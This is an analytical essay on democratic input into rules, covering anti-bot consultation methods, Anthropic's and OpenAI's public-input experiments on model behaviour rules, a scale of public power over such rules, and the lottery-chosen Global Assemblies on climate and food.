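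**Proof of personhood** is meant to show that an account belongs to one person without revealing who. An issuer checks once that a resident is real and has not registered before, for instance by scanning her iris or meeting her. Her phone then stores a secret number. For each consultation, software combines that number with the consultation's name to make a pseudonym, and adds a cryptographic proof that the pseudonym belongs to someone on the register. If she comments twice in a consultation on gas heaters, both comments have the same pseudonym, so the agency can discard one. She gets a different pseudonym for a consultation on schools, and officials cannot link the two pseudonyms.

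In a well-designed system, the state would learn that a registered person had commented but not who they were. The issuer would still know who had registered, and a dishonest issuer could invent people. The system would shut out anyone who could not reach an issuer or refused to have their iris scanned. It also could not stop people from lending their credentials. If residents lent them for $5 each, 20,000 comments would cost $100,000, which would stop a lone person with a script but not a rich campaign.

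**Random invitation** prevents campaigners from choosing who takes part. The air district could pick 5,000 addresses by lottery, as organisers do for a citizens' assembly, and post each a single-use code. Comments without a code would not count, however many a swarm submitted. Random invitation also addresses the problem of unrepresentative respondents, which removing bots does not solve. Much of the British consultation concerned youth vaping, yet people aged 13 to 17 made up only 1% of the individuals who responded, compared with almost 6% of the population. The state would know whom it had invited, and would have to store names separately from answers to avoid learning what each person thought. An invitation-only consultation would also exclude people with no fixed address and most heating engineers, one of whom might have noticed a dangerous mistake in the rules.

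US federal rulemaking is already based on **judging arguments instead of counting them**. Agencies must consider the public's "data, views, or arguments", and courts expect them to answer significant comments, but they do not have to follow the majority. For this reason, *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* calls the reaction to fake comments overwrought, though it agrees that agencies should try to keep them out. In the net neutrality case, an earlier study cited by Spangher and colleagues found only about 1,200 matches between individual comments and the FCC's responses.

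Good arguments sometimes change rules. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies adopted wording from 11% of the comments matched to provisions they revised, and from 26% of those matched to new provisions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. That figure is not directly comparable with the first two, which cover only provisions that agencies changed or added.

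When officials judge comments by their arguments instead of counting them, a million copies carry no more weight than one, and commenters can remain anonymous. But this does not stop a campaign from inventing evidence or burying a useful comment under thousands of plausible ones. It also favours people who can write like lawyers and gives officials more freedom to ignore arguments they dislike. Some questions also depend on how many people are affected. "I cannot afford a new heater" is the same argument whether it is true of ten families or a million. Elected board members also have good reason to care how many voters are angry, whatever they are formally required to weigh.

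An agency can avoid much of this by asking different groups different questions. The air district could take anonymous comments from anyone to find mistakes in its rules, and ask a random sample of residents whether they could afford the fee.

### Why a worldwide consultation is harder

No common register of the world's people exists, so a global consultation would have to rely on many national ones. Some people have no official identity document, and a government could invent citizens to gain influence. If a country with 10 million adults added 5% more invented ones to its register, it would have 500,000 extra participants, more than a thousand times as many as the median Polis conversation attracts. An organiser could set a quota for each country, but a government could still fill its quota with loyal or invented people.

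Accurate registers would be dangerous too. A woman who logs in with her national identity to criticise her government's use of AI may give that government the evidence it needs to punish her. Pseudonyms would offer some protection, but not if the police can search her phone or if the state issues them. An independent issuer would avoid the second problem, but a single company or international body would then decide who counted as a person in every global consultation.

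Identity checks also do little against real people who work for a campaign. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes how, in several African countries, coordinated accounts operate alongside paid influencers, political consultancies and locally recruited operators. These people could pass any test of personhood. Inviting participants at random would make them harder to use, because a campaign could not choose which of its workers were invited. But organisers would first need a way to draw names fairly from places that have no reliable list of residents. Judging comments on their arguments requires no such list, but it does require judges whom people in rival countries trust and who can recognise a good argument in hundreds of languages.

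## Public input into the rules of AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. Each company has asked about 1,000 people what such rules should contain. The companies recruited the participants instead of waiting for comments, which makes it harder for a campaign to flood the consultation, but they also decided what to do with the answers.

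### How a written rule limits later decisions

Anthropic trains models on a written set of principles, called a constitution, with a method it named Constitutional AI. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI judges which better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic uses many of these judgements to train the model towards the preferred kind of response. One sentence in the constitution can therefore affect millions of conversations its author will never see, which makes writing it a form of anticipatory oversight.

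OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that developers and users can override defaults, such as the tone of an answer, but not hard rules. If the housing ministry built its benefits system on an OpenAI model, the ministry would be the developer and its caseworkers the users. The ministry could make its refusal letters friendlier, but it could not switch off the hard rules against helping to break the law. Those rules might lead the model to refuse the minister's order to delay payments in districts that voted against her. Claimants would then have some protection from the minister, but it would depend on rules set by an unelected company.

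A member of the public who gets a sentence into the Spec changes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but the models may not behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec, because training lags behind revisions, cannot cover every situation and sometimes teaches them behavior OpenAI did not intend.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could supply the principles (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

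Participants used Polis, the voting software behind vTaiwan. The researchers wrote 21 opening statements and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the results into training principles in four steps.

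1. **Removing statements.** They took out duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
2. **Choosing by score.** They split the statements into separate ideas and kept the ones with the most support across groups, up to a total of 95 ideas.
3. **Merging.** Three people independently combined statements that said nearly the same thing, then settled their differences.
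4. **Rewording.** They turned each statement into an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The researchers tried to influence the result as little as possible but could not avoid it altogether. For instance, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so in 2023. An AI agent with access to email could do it today, so the proposal would now be one of the most important on the list.

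The choice of 95 ideas also had a large effect. The researchers chose that number to match Anthropic's own constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable. It corresponded to a minimum score of 0.723. Polis found two groups of voters, and a statement with 85% support in both would have just missed, with a score of about 0.7225 (0.85 × 0.85). If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, less popular ideas would have been included.

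Merging removed information about what mattered most to people. Anthropic's constitution used the word "harmless" six times, which gave the idea extra weight in training. In the public's version, an idea that almost everyone supported got no more weight than one that barely passed. Nobody asked participants which principle should take priority when two conflict. For example, a model trying to be "most friendly" might answer a user who is proud of a mistaken theory differently from one trying to be "as unbiased and objective as possible". Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts and acknowledge that resolving them needs much more human input.

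Participants mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation could bridge partisan divides, but some of the agreement must come from how general the statements were. People who all want a respectful AI may still disagree about whether a particular joke is respectful.

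About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. Compared with Anthropic's, it also tended to describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful.

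The two models differed more on a test of social bias, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't include enough information to answer it. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, which included age, religion and nationality. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

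In a test of political opinions, the public's constitution made the model's answers 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion. That would be consistent with the participants' request for an impartial AI.

The same model was more willing to answer controversial questions that evidence could settle. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer. Human raters also compared how harmful the two models were. The models' scores differed by 22 points on the scale used to rank chess players, which means raters would choose one model over the other about 53% of the time. But Huang and colleagues label this score "harmlessness"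 in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

These results show that different principles produce a different model, but not that it matters who wrote them, since the same list written by an Anthropic employee would have produced the same model. The case for asking the public has to rest on people's right to a say in rules that affect them, or on evidence that they think of things the company would miss. The emphasis on disability is some evidence of the latter. Huang and colleagues also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

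Anthropic used the public's constitution only for a research model. But *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model it released.

### OpenAI's study of 2025

In May 2023 OpenAI launched a grant programme for experiments in democratic decision-making about AI. OODA Loop reports that the programme led to a Collective Alignment team, set up to build public input into OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes the Spec's first draft as complementing this team's work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that by February 2025 the company was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people and wanted much broader input in future.

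OpenAI's main study, *Collective alignment* (August 2025), had over 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their views in their native language. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and gave reasons. OpenAI chose the prompts and did not ask anyone to read the whole Spec. Comparing answers showed participants what a rule would mean in practice, which Anthropic's participants never saw.

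To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Four answers form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement by pair, people and the model ordered about five of the six the same way, compared with three by chance. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's more closely than rankings based only on the Spec's text would.

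Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into changes to the Spec. In one, an AI looked for patterns in them, proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read responses from a million people.

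OpenAI's staff reviewed the final proposals without showing them to the participants. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to rules with more authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a company that sells AI services, describes one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whichever party or politician it concerns, as long as the content does not exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants wanted to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.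 LLMBase observes that organisations can more readily adopt public input that fits their existing values.

OpenAI was probably right about tailored political content. The study showed participants one prompt at a time, so they could not properly weigh the danger of ten million leaflets, each written to sway a single voter. Someone ranking answers to a request for one leaflet has little reason to imagine that. A citizens' assembly could have heard evidence about political targeting and might well have agreed with OpenAI, which then would not have had to overrule anybody.

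### The rules in force in late 2026

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it reorganises the rules around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The public apparently had no formal part in the revision. Under the process OpenAI described in March, any employee may propose a change, staff from across the company approve the final text, and public feedback is one source of ideas. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the public where they disagreed with the new Spec, but only after publishing it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users give instructions within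 them.

Publishing the text at least lets outsiders see what has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had lowered the authority of a rule about controlling side effects, so users can now explicitly override it. One such side effect could be an agent deleting records that another office needs while tidying a ministry's files. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the change, although it may make little practical difference. A public body with a formal role could have asked OpenAI to justify the change before it took effect.

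He was happier about a new section that requires the model to support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down. The section makes it more likely that somebody can correct the AI, but it doesn't give the public any more say over who can do so.

It is harder to tell whether the public had a part in Anthropic's current constitution, a document of about eighty pages from January 2026. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no outside body reviewed it and that Anthropic could change it tomorrow. The essay is unreliable on who took part, because it also claims that outsiders had no part in the Model Spec, a claim that OpenAI's 2025 study contradicts. Even if Anthropic consulted people, there is no evidence that they could have blocked a clause.

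### Six levels of public power

Ovadya and colleagues propose the Democracy Levels, a scale modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It measures how much power over a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process. Their example is a set of rules on how an AI may try to persuade people.

| Level | Role of the democratic process | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
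|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | Informs | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | Participants write complete rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them in a way it fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds | The company must apply the participants' rules unless an agreed procedure finds that it cannot |
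| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever an agreed condition occurs, such as the planned release of a new model |
| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to hold such processes |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. For example, it might only consult the public about releasing a model, but use a binding process to decide how the model should behave.

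Ovadya and colleagues consider Anthropic's experiment "arguably" a move from level 0 to level 1. Participants informed the training of a model, but Anthropic had not committed to accepting their principles or said how it would decide. It could have reached level 2 by promising, for example, to train its next product on every idea that scored above 0.7 unless the idea failed a safety test published in advance. If Anthropic had kept no veto at all, the same process could have been at level 3.

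OpenAI's 2025 study also belongs at level 1. The company decided when to hold it, which prompts to show and which proposals to accept. Its participants had less control over the wording than Anthropic's, who wrote and voted on the statements themselves, but they had more effect on a real product. The October 2026 revision is at level 0, because OpenAI had all the formal authority and the disagreement it invited could only influence a later version. Anthropic's current constitution is probably at level 0 too, though the evidence is thin. vTaiwan is a little above level 1, because the government is supposed to explain why if it rejects a result.

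Meta has gone further than this. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep individual posts, and Meta treats those rulings as binding, so Ovadya and colleagues place them at level 4. The board's advice on general policy is only at level 1. The board was not designed to represent the public, so even its binding decisions are not democratic.

The framework therefore also includes criteria for the quality of a process, such as whether participants resemble the population, whether they have heard the relevant evidence, whether somebody could manipulate the result, and whether the organisation is technically and legally able to bind itself. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a poor process more power can be risky. If OpenAI's study had been binding, the company might have had to allow individually targeted political content based on the views of people who had never heard the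 case against it.

### What the companies still control

A company that runs its own consultation chooses what to ask the public. Anthropic and OpenAI asked how a chatbot should answer, but not whether to release a more powerful model or sell one to a security ministry. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover a company's organisational decisions and could distract people from them. This is a serious weakness where power is concerned, because a government could use a polite and impartial model to decide whose passport to cancel.

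The company also decides how people's answers become rules. It can get a text that suits it without falsifying votes, by moving the cut-off or ruling a statement irrelevant. Anthropic's researchers published their data and code, so outsiders can repeat the selection with a different cut-off, and OpenAI published its participants' responses. This makes manipulation easier to detect, but critics who find a fault have no power to correct it. An independent organiser, of the kind Ovadya and colleagues compare to a supplier of election systems, would be a better safeguard.

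Above all, the company can ignore the result or never ask again. Ovadya and colleagues accept that the early trials were imperfect, but argue that they help organisations build the knowledge and capacity for something more ambitious. There is good evidence for this. Anthropic learned from its pilots that participants who saw no example statements were often confused about what to propose, and OpenAI learned that its automated method could miss a sign of suicidal intent. If a company had started with a binding vote, it might have had to train its models on the results of such mistakes.

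The reply is weaker because the public's power does not appear to have grown along with the methods. From 2023 to late 2026, neither company is known to have gone beyond level 1 on the rules for its models. The trials also left out some of what a binding process would need most. Participants did not discuss the rules with one another or decide which principle should take priority in a conflict, and nobody had to state in advance what would justify a veto.

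A company could test all of this on one subject while keeping control of everything else. For instance, it could let an assembly write the rules on tailored political content and commit to following them for two years. Ovadya and colleagues specifically allow for binding decisions with a time limit.

Some people would rather leave the rules to individual users or to governments. Ovadya and colleagues agree that users should make most choices themselves, but personal settings cannot address effects on other people. A voter who turns off political persuasion in her own chatbot still has to live with a government elected by people who left it on. Governments can pass binding rules, but they may be slow, their authority ends at the border, and some politicians want to entrench their own power. Still, assemblies and governments work better together, because a company's promise to obey an assembly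 would be more reliable if a court could enforce it.

A binding procedure can also give power to the wrong people. The Effective Altruism Forum essay praises Arbitrum, a cryptocurrency organisation whose members vote on changes to its constitution. Such a change takes 37 days and requires minimum participation, so nobody can rewrite the rules quickly and quietly. But the essay, written by someone who worked there, also reports that participation in votes was only about 10% and that a spending proposal passed because its backers held enough tokens, which serve as votes.

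Choosing participants by lottery would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to decide which population to draw them from. Anthropic's participants all lived in the United States, as did about a third of OpenAI's, although the country has about 4% of the world's people. This did limited harm while the companies were free to ignore the results. If the results were binding, a few hundred Americans could decide what an AI may say to voters in Indonesia.

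## The Global Assembly, chosen by lottery from the world's population

A lottery covering the whole world would avoid giving one country's residents the power to write rules for everyone else. In 2021 a group of civil society organisations held the first such lottery, selecting 100 people for the Global Assembly. The assembly met online to discuss climate change and sent a declaration to COP26, that year's UN climate summit. No government or UN body had asked for it. A second assembly, of 105 people, discussed food and climate in early 2026.

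### How the organisers found 100 people

Nobody has a list of the world's residents, so the organisers drew places before they drew people. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), they used NASA data on population density. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) describe the rest of the process in their evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*. (They had no say in the assembly's decisions, but their research centre was a founding partner, and Curato chaired an advisory committee.)

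In July 2021 an algorithm picked 100 points on the world map. Points were more likely to fall where more people lived, but a cap limited the number in the most populous countries. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States.

The organisers then looked for a community organisation near each point to act as a local host. Each host was supposed to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. Together the hosts found 675, nearly seven per point. A second lottery chose one candidate from each point so that the 100 winners roughly matched the world's adult population.

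| | Target | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 49.6% | 50% |
| Aged 60 or over | 18.1% | 17% |
| No schooling, or left school before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left education at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Do not think climate change is a global crisis | 33.1% | 32% |

The match is good, though highly educated people got five seats too many. But the lottery was less random than the table suggests. Hosts were not supposed to recruit anyone they knew, but some members were friends of their hosts or had worked with them. Covid-19 restrictions often prevented hosts from knocking on doors. A host in a Latin American city said that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous, so "you have to find people who are in your life". In such places, only people who knew somebody at a charity had a chance of being selected.

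### What one seat stands for

In an assembly of 100 seats, each seat represents about 82 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, would get a seat in roughly one assembly out of ten.

Luck also affects much larger countries. Japan has about 1.6% of the world's people but got no seat in 2021, while Singapore, with 0.07%, got one. In a simple lottery for 100 seats, a country of Japan's size would get no seat about one time in five (0.984^100 ≈ 0.20).

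The same problem arises for groups that live in many countries. Take a group that makes up 10% of humanity, or 820 million people. It should get ten seats, but the number will vary. The probability that it gets exactly *k* seats out of 100 is

C(100, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* seats from 100. For four seats the result is 1.59%, for three 0.59%, for two 0.16%, and for one or none about 0.03%. Altogether, the group has about a 2.4% chance of getting fewer than five seats, which is less than half its share.

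That is a small risk for one group, but organisers care about many groups. With 20 groups of this size and independent results, the chance that at least one got fewer than five seats would be about 38%. A group that makes up 1% of humanity would have no seat in 37% of assemblies. A thousand members would almost remove the first problem but would need ten times as many hosts and interpreters.

### Quotas and equal chances

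Organisers usually deal with this by setting quotas, a method called stratified selection. They decide how many seats should go to women, people over 60 and so on, then draw lots only among panels that meet the quotas. The drawback is that volunteers no longer have equal chances of being chosen.

Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people to volunteer for 100 seats, and 1,600 of them stayed in education until at least 20. Educated people are often keener to take part, so 400 of them volunteer, compared with 100 of the other 8,400. An equal lottery among the 500 volunteers would give the educated group about 80 seats, although it makes up 16% of those invited. Quotas of 16 and 84 seats would match the invited population, but an educated volunteer would then have a 4% chance of a seat (16 out of 400) and any other volunteer an 84% chance.

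Each group gets one seat for every 100 people invited (16 out of 1,600 and 84 out of 8,400), although the result looks very unfair to the educated volunteers. The quotas correct for the different rates of volunteering, but they can't make the volunteers typical of their group. The 100 who said yes are a little over 1% of those asked, and may have more free time or stronger opinions than the rest.

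Meeting several quotas at once is harder. For example, a panel of two might need one woman and one man, and also one younger and one older person. Three young women, one older man, one older woman and one young man volunteer. A young woman can only serve with the older man, and the older woman only with the young man, which leaves four possible panels. A simple method picks one of the two men at random and then a suitable partner, but a better method gives each of the four panels the same chance.

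| Volunteer | Chance if a man is picked first | Chance if the four panels are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three young women | 17% | 25% |
| Older man | 50% | 75% |
| Older woman | 50% | 25% |
| Young man | 50% | 25% |

Equal chances would mean 33% for everyone, but the quotas make that impossible because every panel with a young woman needs the same older man. The least favoured volunteers can have at most a 25% chance.

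Real assemblies have far too many possible panels to list. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) developed software, described in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, that chooses by lottery among panels that meet the quotas and makes volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. On data from ten assemblies, it gave volunteers much more equal chances than the best method then in use. Organisers had already used it for more than 40 assemblies.

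A global lottery adds another constraint, because each place can send only one person. A candidate's chance of selection therefore depends partly on how much recruiting the local host has done. If one host finds five candidates and another finds ten, the average chance is 20% for the first group and 10% for the second. No algorithm can correct this after the hosts have finished recruiting.

### Replacing members who leave

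Members also drop out, and some are more likely to than others. Suppose 20 of 100 members have little schooling and a quarter of them leave, while only 5% of the other 80 do. The assembly loses nine people, five of them with little schooling. If the organisers had chosen nine reserves to mirror the assembly, only about two would have little schooling, so that group would end up with 17 seats instead of 20.

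*Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing reserves according to who is likely to leave. The method estimates each member's chance of dropping out from records of past assemblies, then picks the reserves who would best restore the balance. Here that would mean five reserves with little schooling and four others. On real data, it kept assemblies more representative than current practice while needing fewer reserves. The estimates may be poor for a world assembly, though, because records from countries with reliable electricity are of little use for predicting whether a farmer who has to borrow a generator will drop out.

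A world assembly can most easily replace members who leave with candidates who lost the local draw, since they can use the same host and interpreter. But if a woman of 65 leaves and the other candidates at her location are all young men, replacing her with one of them will unbalance the panel by age and sex. A replacement who joins in the eighth week has also missed most of the evidence. A Global Assembly document lists 98 participants in 2021, which suggests that two of the 100 seats ended up empty, but that figure does not show how many sessions each participant missed.

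### Sixty-eight hours on video calls

The members met for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator. Each received 600 dollars. The campaign group UNA-UK reports that 70% of them earned 10 dollars a day or less, so for most the payment was at least two months' income. Some had to spend it on equipment or on a safe place to join the calls. Curato and colleagues also found isolated cases of members not being paid.

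Local support cost much more than the members' pay. The Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* lists a planned grant of 3,500 dollars for each host, including 700 for the member. For 100 hosts, that comes to 350,000 dollars, or about 51 dollars for each hour a member spent in the assembly. This total does not include facilitators or central staff.

Hosts, who received grants, lent members tablets, kept offices open at night and explained the expert talks. One bought a member new clothes because he felt badly dressed for an international meeting. Even so, taking part was far harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

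Members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed an interpreter. Everything passed through English, including the expert talks and the facilitators' instructions. Interpreters often had to reduce a long story to one sentence. A member in South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that another member's interpreter was giving opinions that member had not expressed. Members who spoke English seemed more confident and appeared to dominate the discussion.

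The organisers asked members to compare their declaration with the results of COP26, using an automatic translation. One English speaker could do this easily because she had followed the summit in the English-language press. She objected that others had not and asked for more time for them, and the facilitator agreed. Curato and colleagues suggest that future assemblies could put people who share a language in the same group. Members could then speak at full length, though they would also meet fewer people from elsewhere. AI interpreting could help mixed groups, but other members would struggle to notice mistakes in a language that few people speak.

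### Members under repressive governments

In authoritarian countries, hosts found it difficult to approach strangers about a political event. Some regional organisers needed legal advice on how to pay hosts, because the authorities took at least a year to approve an online activity of this kind. The government probably tolerates a host that can work openly in such a country, and the host may choose candidates who will not endanger that tolerance.

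Once selected, members may keep quiet about their own governments. This matters more when a country has many seats, and China alone had 18. A transcript cannot show whether a member who never criticises her government agrees with it, fears it or is being polite. One member in Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but said nothing because they did not want to hurt the feelings of a Chinese member of the group.

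Secret votes and pseudonyms would help, as would publishing members' statements without naming their countries. Curato and colleagues identified members only by region in their evaluation. But when a member joins from a host's office and speaks through an interpreter, at least the host and the interpreter can hear everything she says. For some subjects, organisers may have to choose between leaving a country out and accepting that its members cannot speak freely.

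### Who chose the question and the experts

According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, a committee of nine experts chose the question assembly members had to consider, which was how humanity could deal with climate change and ecological damage fairly and effectively. The committee also prepared the information booklet and advised on speakers. It decided to focus on what governments could do within five years, which left little room for proposals to give up economic growth. It also paid more attention to cutting emissions than to coping with floods and droughts, although many assembly members had already suffered from these.

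The members' discussions had much the same gaps. When they were recruited, almost a third of the members said that climate change was not a global crisis or that they did not think of it as one, yet nobody denied climate change in the discussions that Curato and colleagues studied. Some of these members may have changed their minds, and others may have stayed silent. The recruitment question may also have been a bad measure of their views, because several members felt they had known too little to answer it.

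Many members treated the assembly as a school, seeing the facilitators as teachers and trusting the experts more than one another. Most experts appeared in recorded videos, so nobody could question them. The effect was clearest with ecocide, the proposed crime of destroying nature on a large scale. The only speaker with ecocide as a listed topic was the director of a foundation that campaigns to outlaw it. Outlawing ecocide became one of the main recommendations, but the groups never looked closely at how such a law would work or whether it would be effective.

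None of this proves that the committee steered the result. Different experts might have led to the same recommendations, and members had good reason to want polluters punished. An organiser could test this by splitting the members in half and letting people with opposing views choose the experts for each half. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the choice of experts would be unlikely to explain them.

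### What the assembly achieved at COP26

Members read out an interim draft of their People's Declaration at the summit on 1 November 2021. They ratified the final version on 18 December (Global Assembly, 2022), five weeks after the summit ended.

Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly had influenced climate policy, although the UN secretary-general endorsed it and its organisers spoke at five events in the zone for accredited delegates. They give several reasons. The organisers knew how to run assemblies but had little experience of climate diplomacy and no time to campaign. The question was so broad that the answers were too general for negotiators to use. Nobody at the summit had agreed beforehand to consider the declaration or reply to it.

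Some organisers had expected institutions to ignore the members, and mainly wanted to show that a world assembly was possible. They did show this, but many members had hoped for more. One member from Western Asia said that world leaders had ignored the people before and "will not listen now".

The assembly had more effect on the members themselves. In a survey, 97% of those who replied called the experience very or quite valuable. Some became activists in their communities, and one left their job to work for an environmental organisation.

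### The second assembly, on food

The second assembly began on 17 January 2026 as part of a larger project, the Global Citizens' Assembly. Members had to decide whether and how people should change the way they produce, share and eat food so that everyone is fed and the world can deal with climate change.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 105 |
| Countries and territories | 49 | At least 60 |
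| Length | 68 hours | 42 hours |
| Candidates each host should find | 4–6 | 5–10 |
| Extra weight for places vulnerable to climate change | No | Yes, slight |
| Support from a government | None at the start | Brazil |

The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains the new lottery rules. The first assembly was criticized for having no member from Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, so the new rules give extra weight to vulnerable places. This makes the lottery less equal, because people in those places now have a better chance of being chosen than everyone else. There is a good argument for favoring them, since they have the most to lose. But someone has to decide which places count as vulnerable, and on another subject, such as trade or AI, the list would be different and perhaps more controversial. Even with 60 countries included, more than 100 had no member.

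The assembly finished on 14 March with 22 "calls to action". One is for governments to reserve at least three-quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable practices, and another is to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming. The members called for binding standards and penalties for companies, and rejected the idea that shoppers should solve the problem by buying different food.

Every call had the support of at least 85% of members, or 90 of the 105 if all of them voted. Support for the position on forests and animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions, including among people from livestock-farming communities. These figures come from Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026), an article by Rich Wilson, who works for the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisations behind the assembly. Wilson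 writes that "nobody engineered" the shift. Brazil is unlikely to have steered the members towards less animal farming, since it is among the world's largest beef exporters, but that doesn't rule out influence from the organisers or experts. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether support rose because members learned something or because the materials were biased.

The members also had only 42 hours for 22 calls, or less than two hours per call, even if they had spent none of that time learning about food or getting to know one another. That seems enough to agree that subsidies should reward sustainable farming, but not to work out what would happen to a small farmer who lost a subsidy.

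### Who answered

The second assembly was better connected than the first. An event page for the Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead* announced that Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate summit, would invite the assembly to report back at UN talks in Bonn and at COP31. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the organisers also presented the assembly's calls to policymakers and journalists at London Climate Action Week in June 2026.

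An invitation to report does not oblige anyone to answer. COP31 ended in November 2026 with little action on food and no agreement (Gustin, 2026, *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems*). No government or UN body appears to have replied formally to the 22 calls.

Nearly 200 governments have to agree at the summit, so it would be unfair to blame the assembly for the summit's failure, and no single government could promise that the summit would adopt the members' recommendations. But a government or a UN office could promise to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, as Taiwan's ministries are supposed to do for vTaiwan. This would cost little and give the members and journalists a definite answer to criticise.

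### Local assemblies or a global one?

Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of the research centre GovLab, and Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, argue for local assemblies, and much of what happened in 2021 supports their argument. A local assembly needs few interpreters, and its members can meet in person and discuss a question they understand from experience. Above all, a council or ministry usually has the power to act on their answer. The Paris assembly helped write a bill that the city council then adopted, whereas the Global Assembly had no equivalent body to send a bill to.

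Some participants in the Global Assembly wanted to work locally too. A member in West Africa said villages needed their own assemblies. A host in South Asia called citizens' assemblies "global north terms" that meant little to people there. Six of the ten people who ran the 2021 assembly were based in Europe, although 85% of its members came from poorer regions. Local organisers could start from forms of public discussion their neighbours already use.

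Supporters of a global assembly reply that there is no need to choose between national and global assemblies. Tubiana and Toni (2024), two prominent figures in climate diplomacy, argue for holding both. The Global Citizens' Assembly combines its lottery with community assemblies that anyone can organise. Its *Global assemblies* describes how Anna Mbabazi, a Ugandan farmer, took part in 2026 and then brought the discussion to her village.

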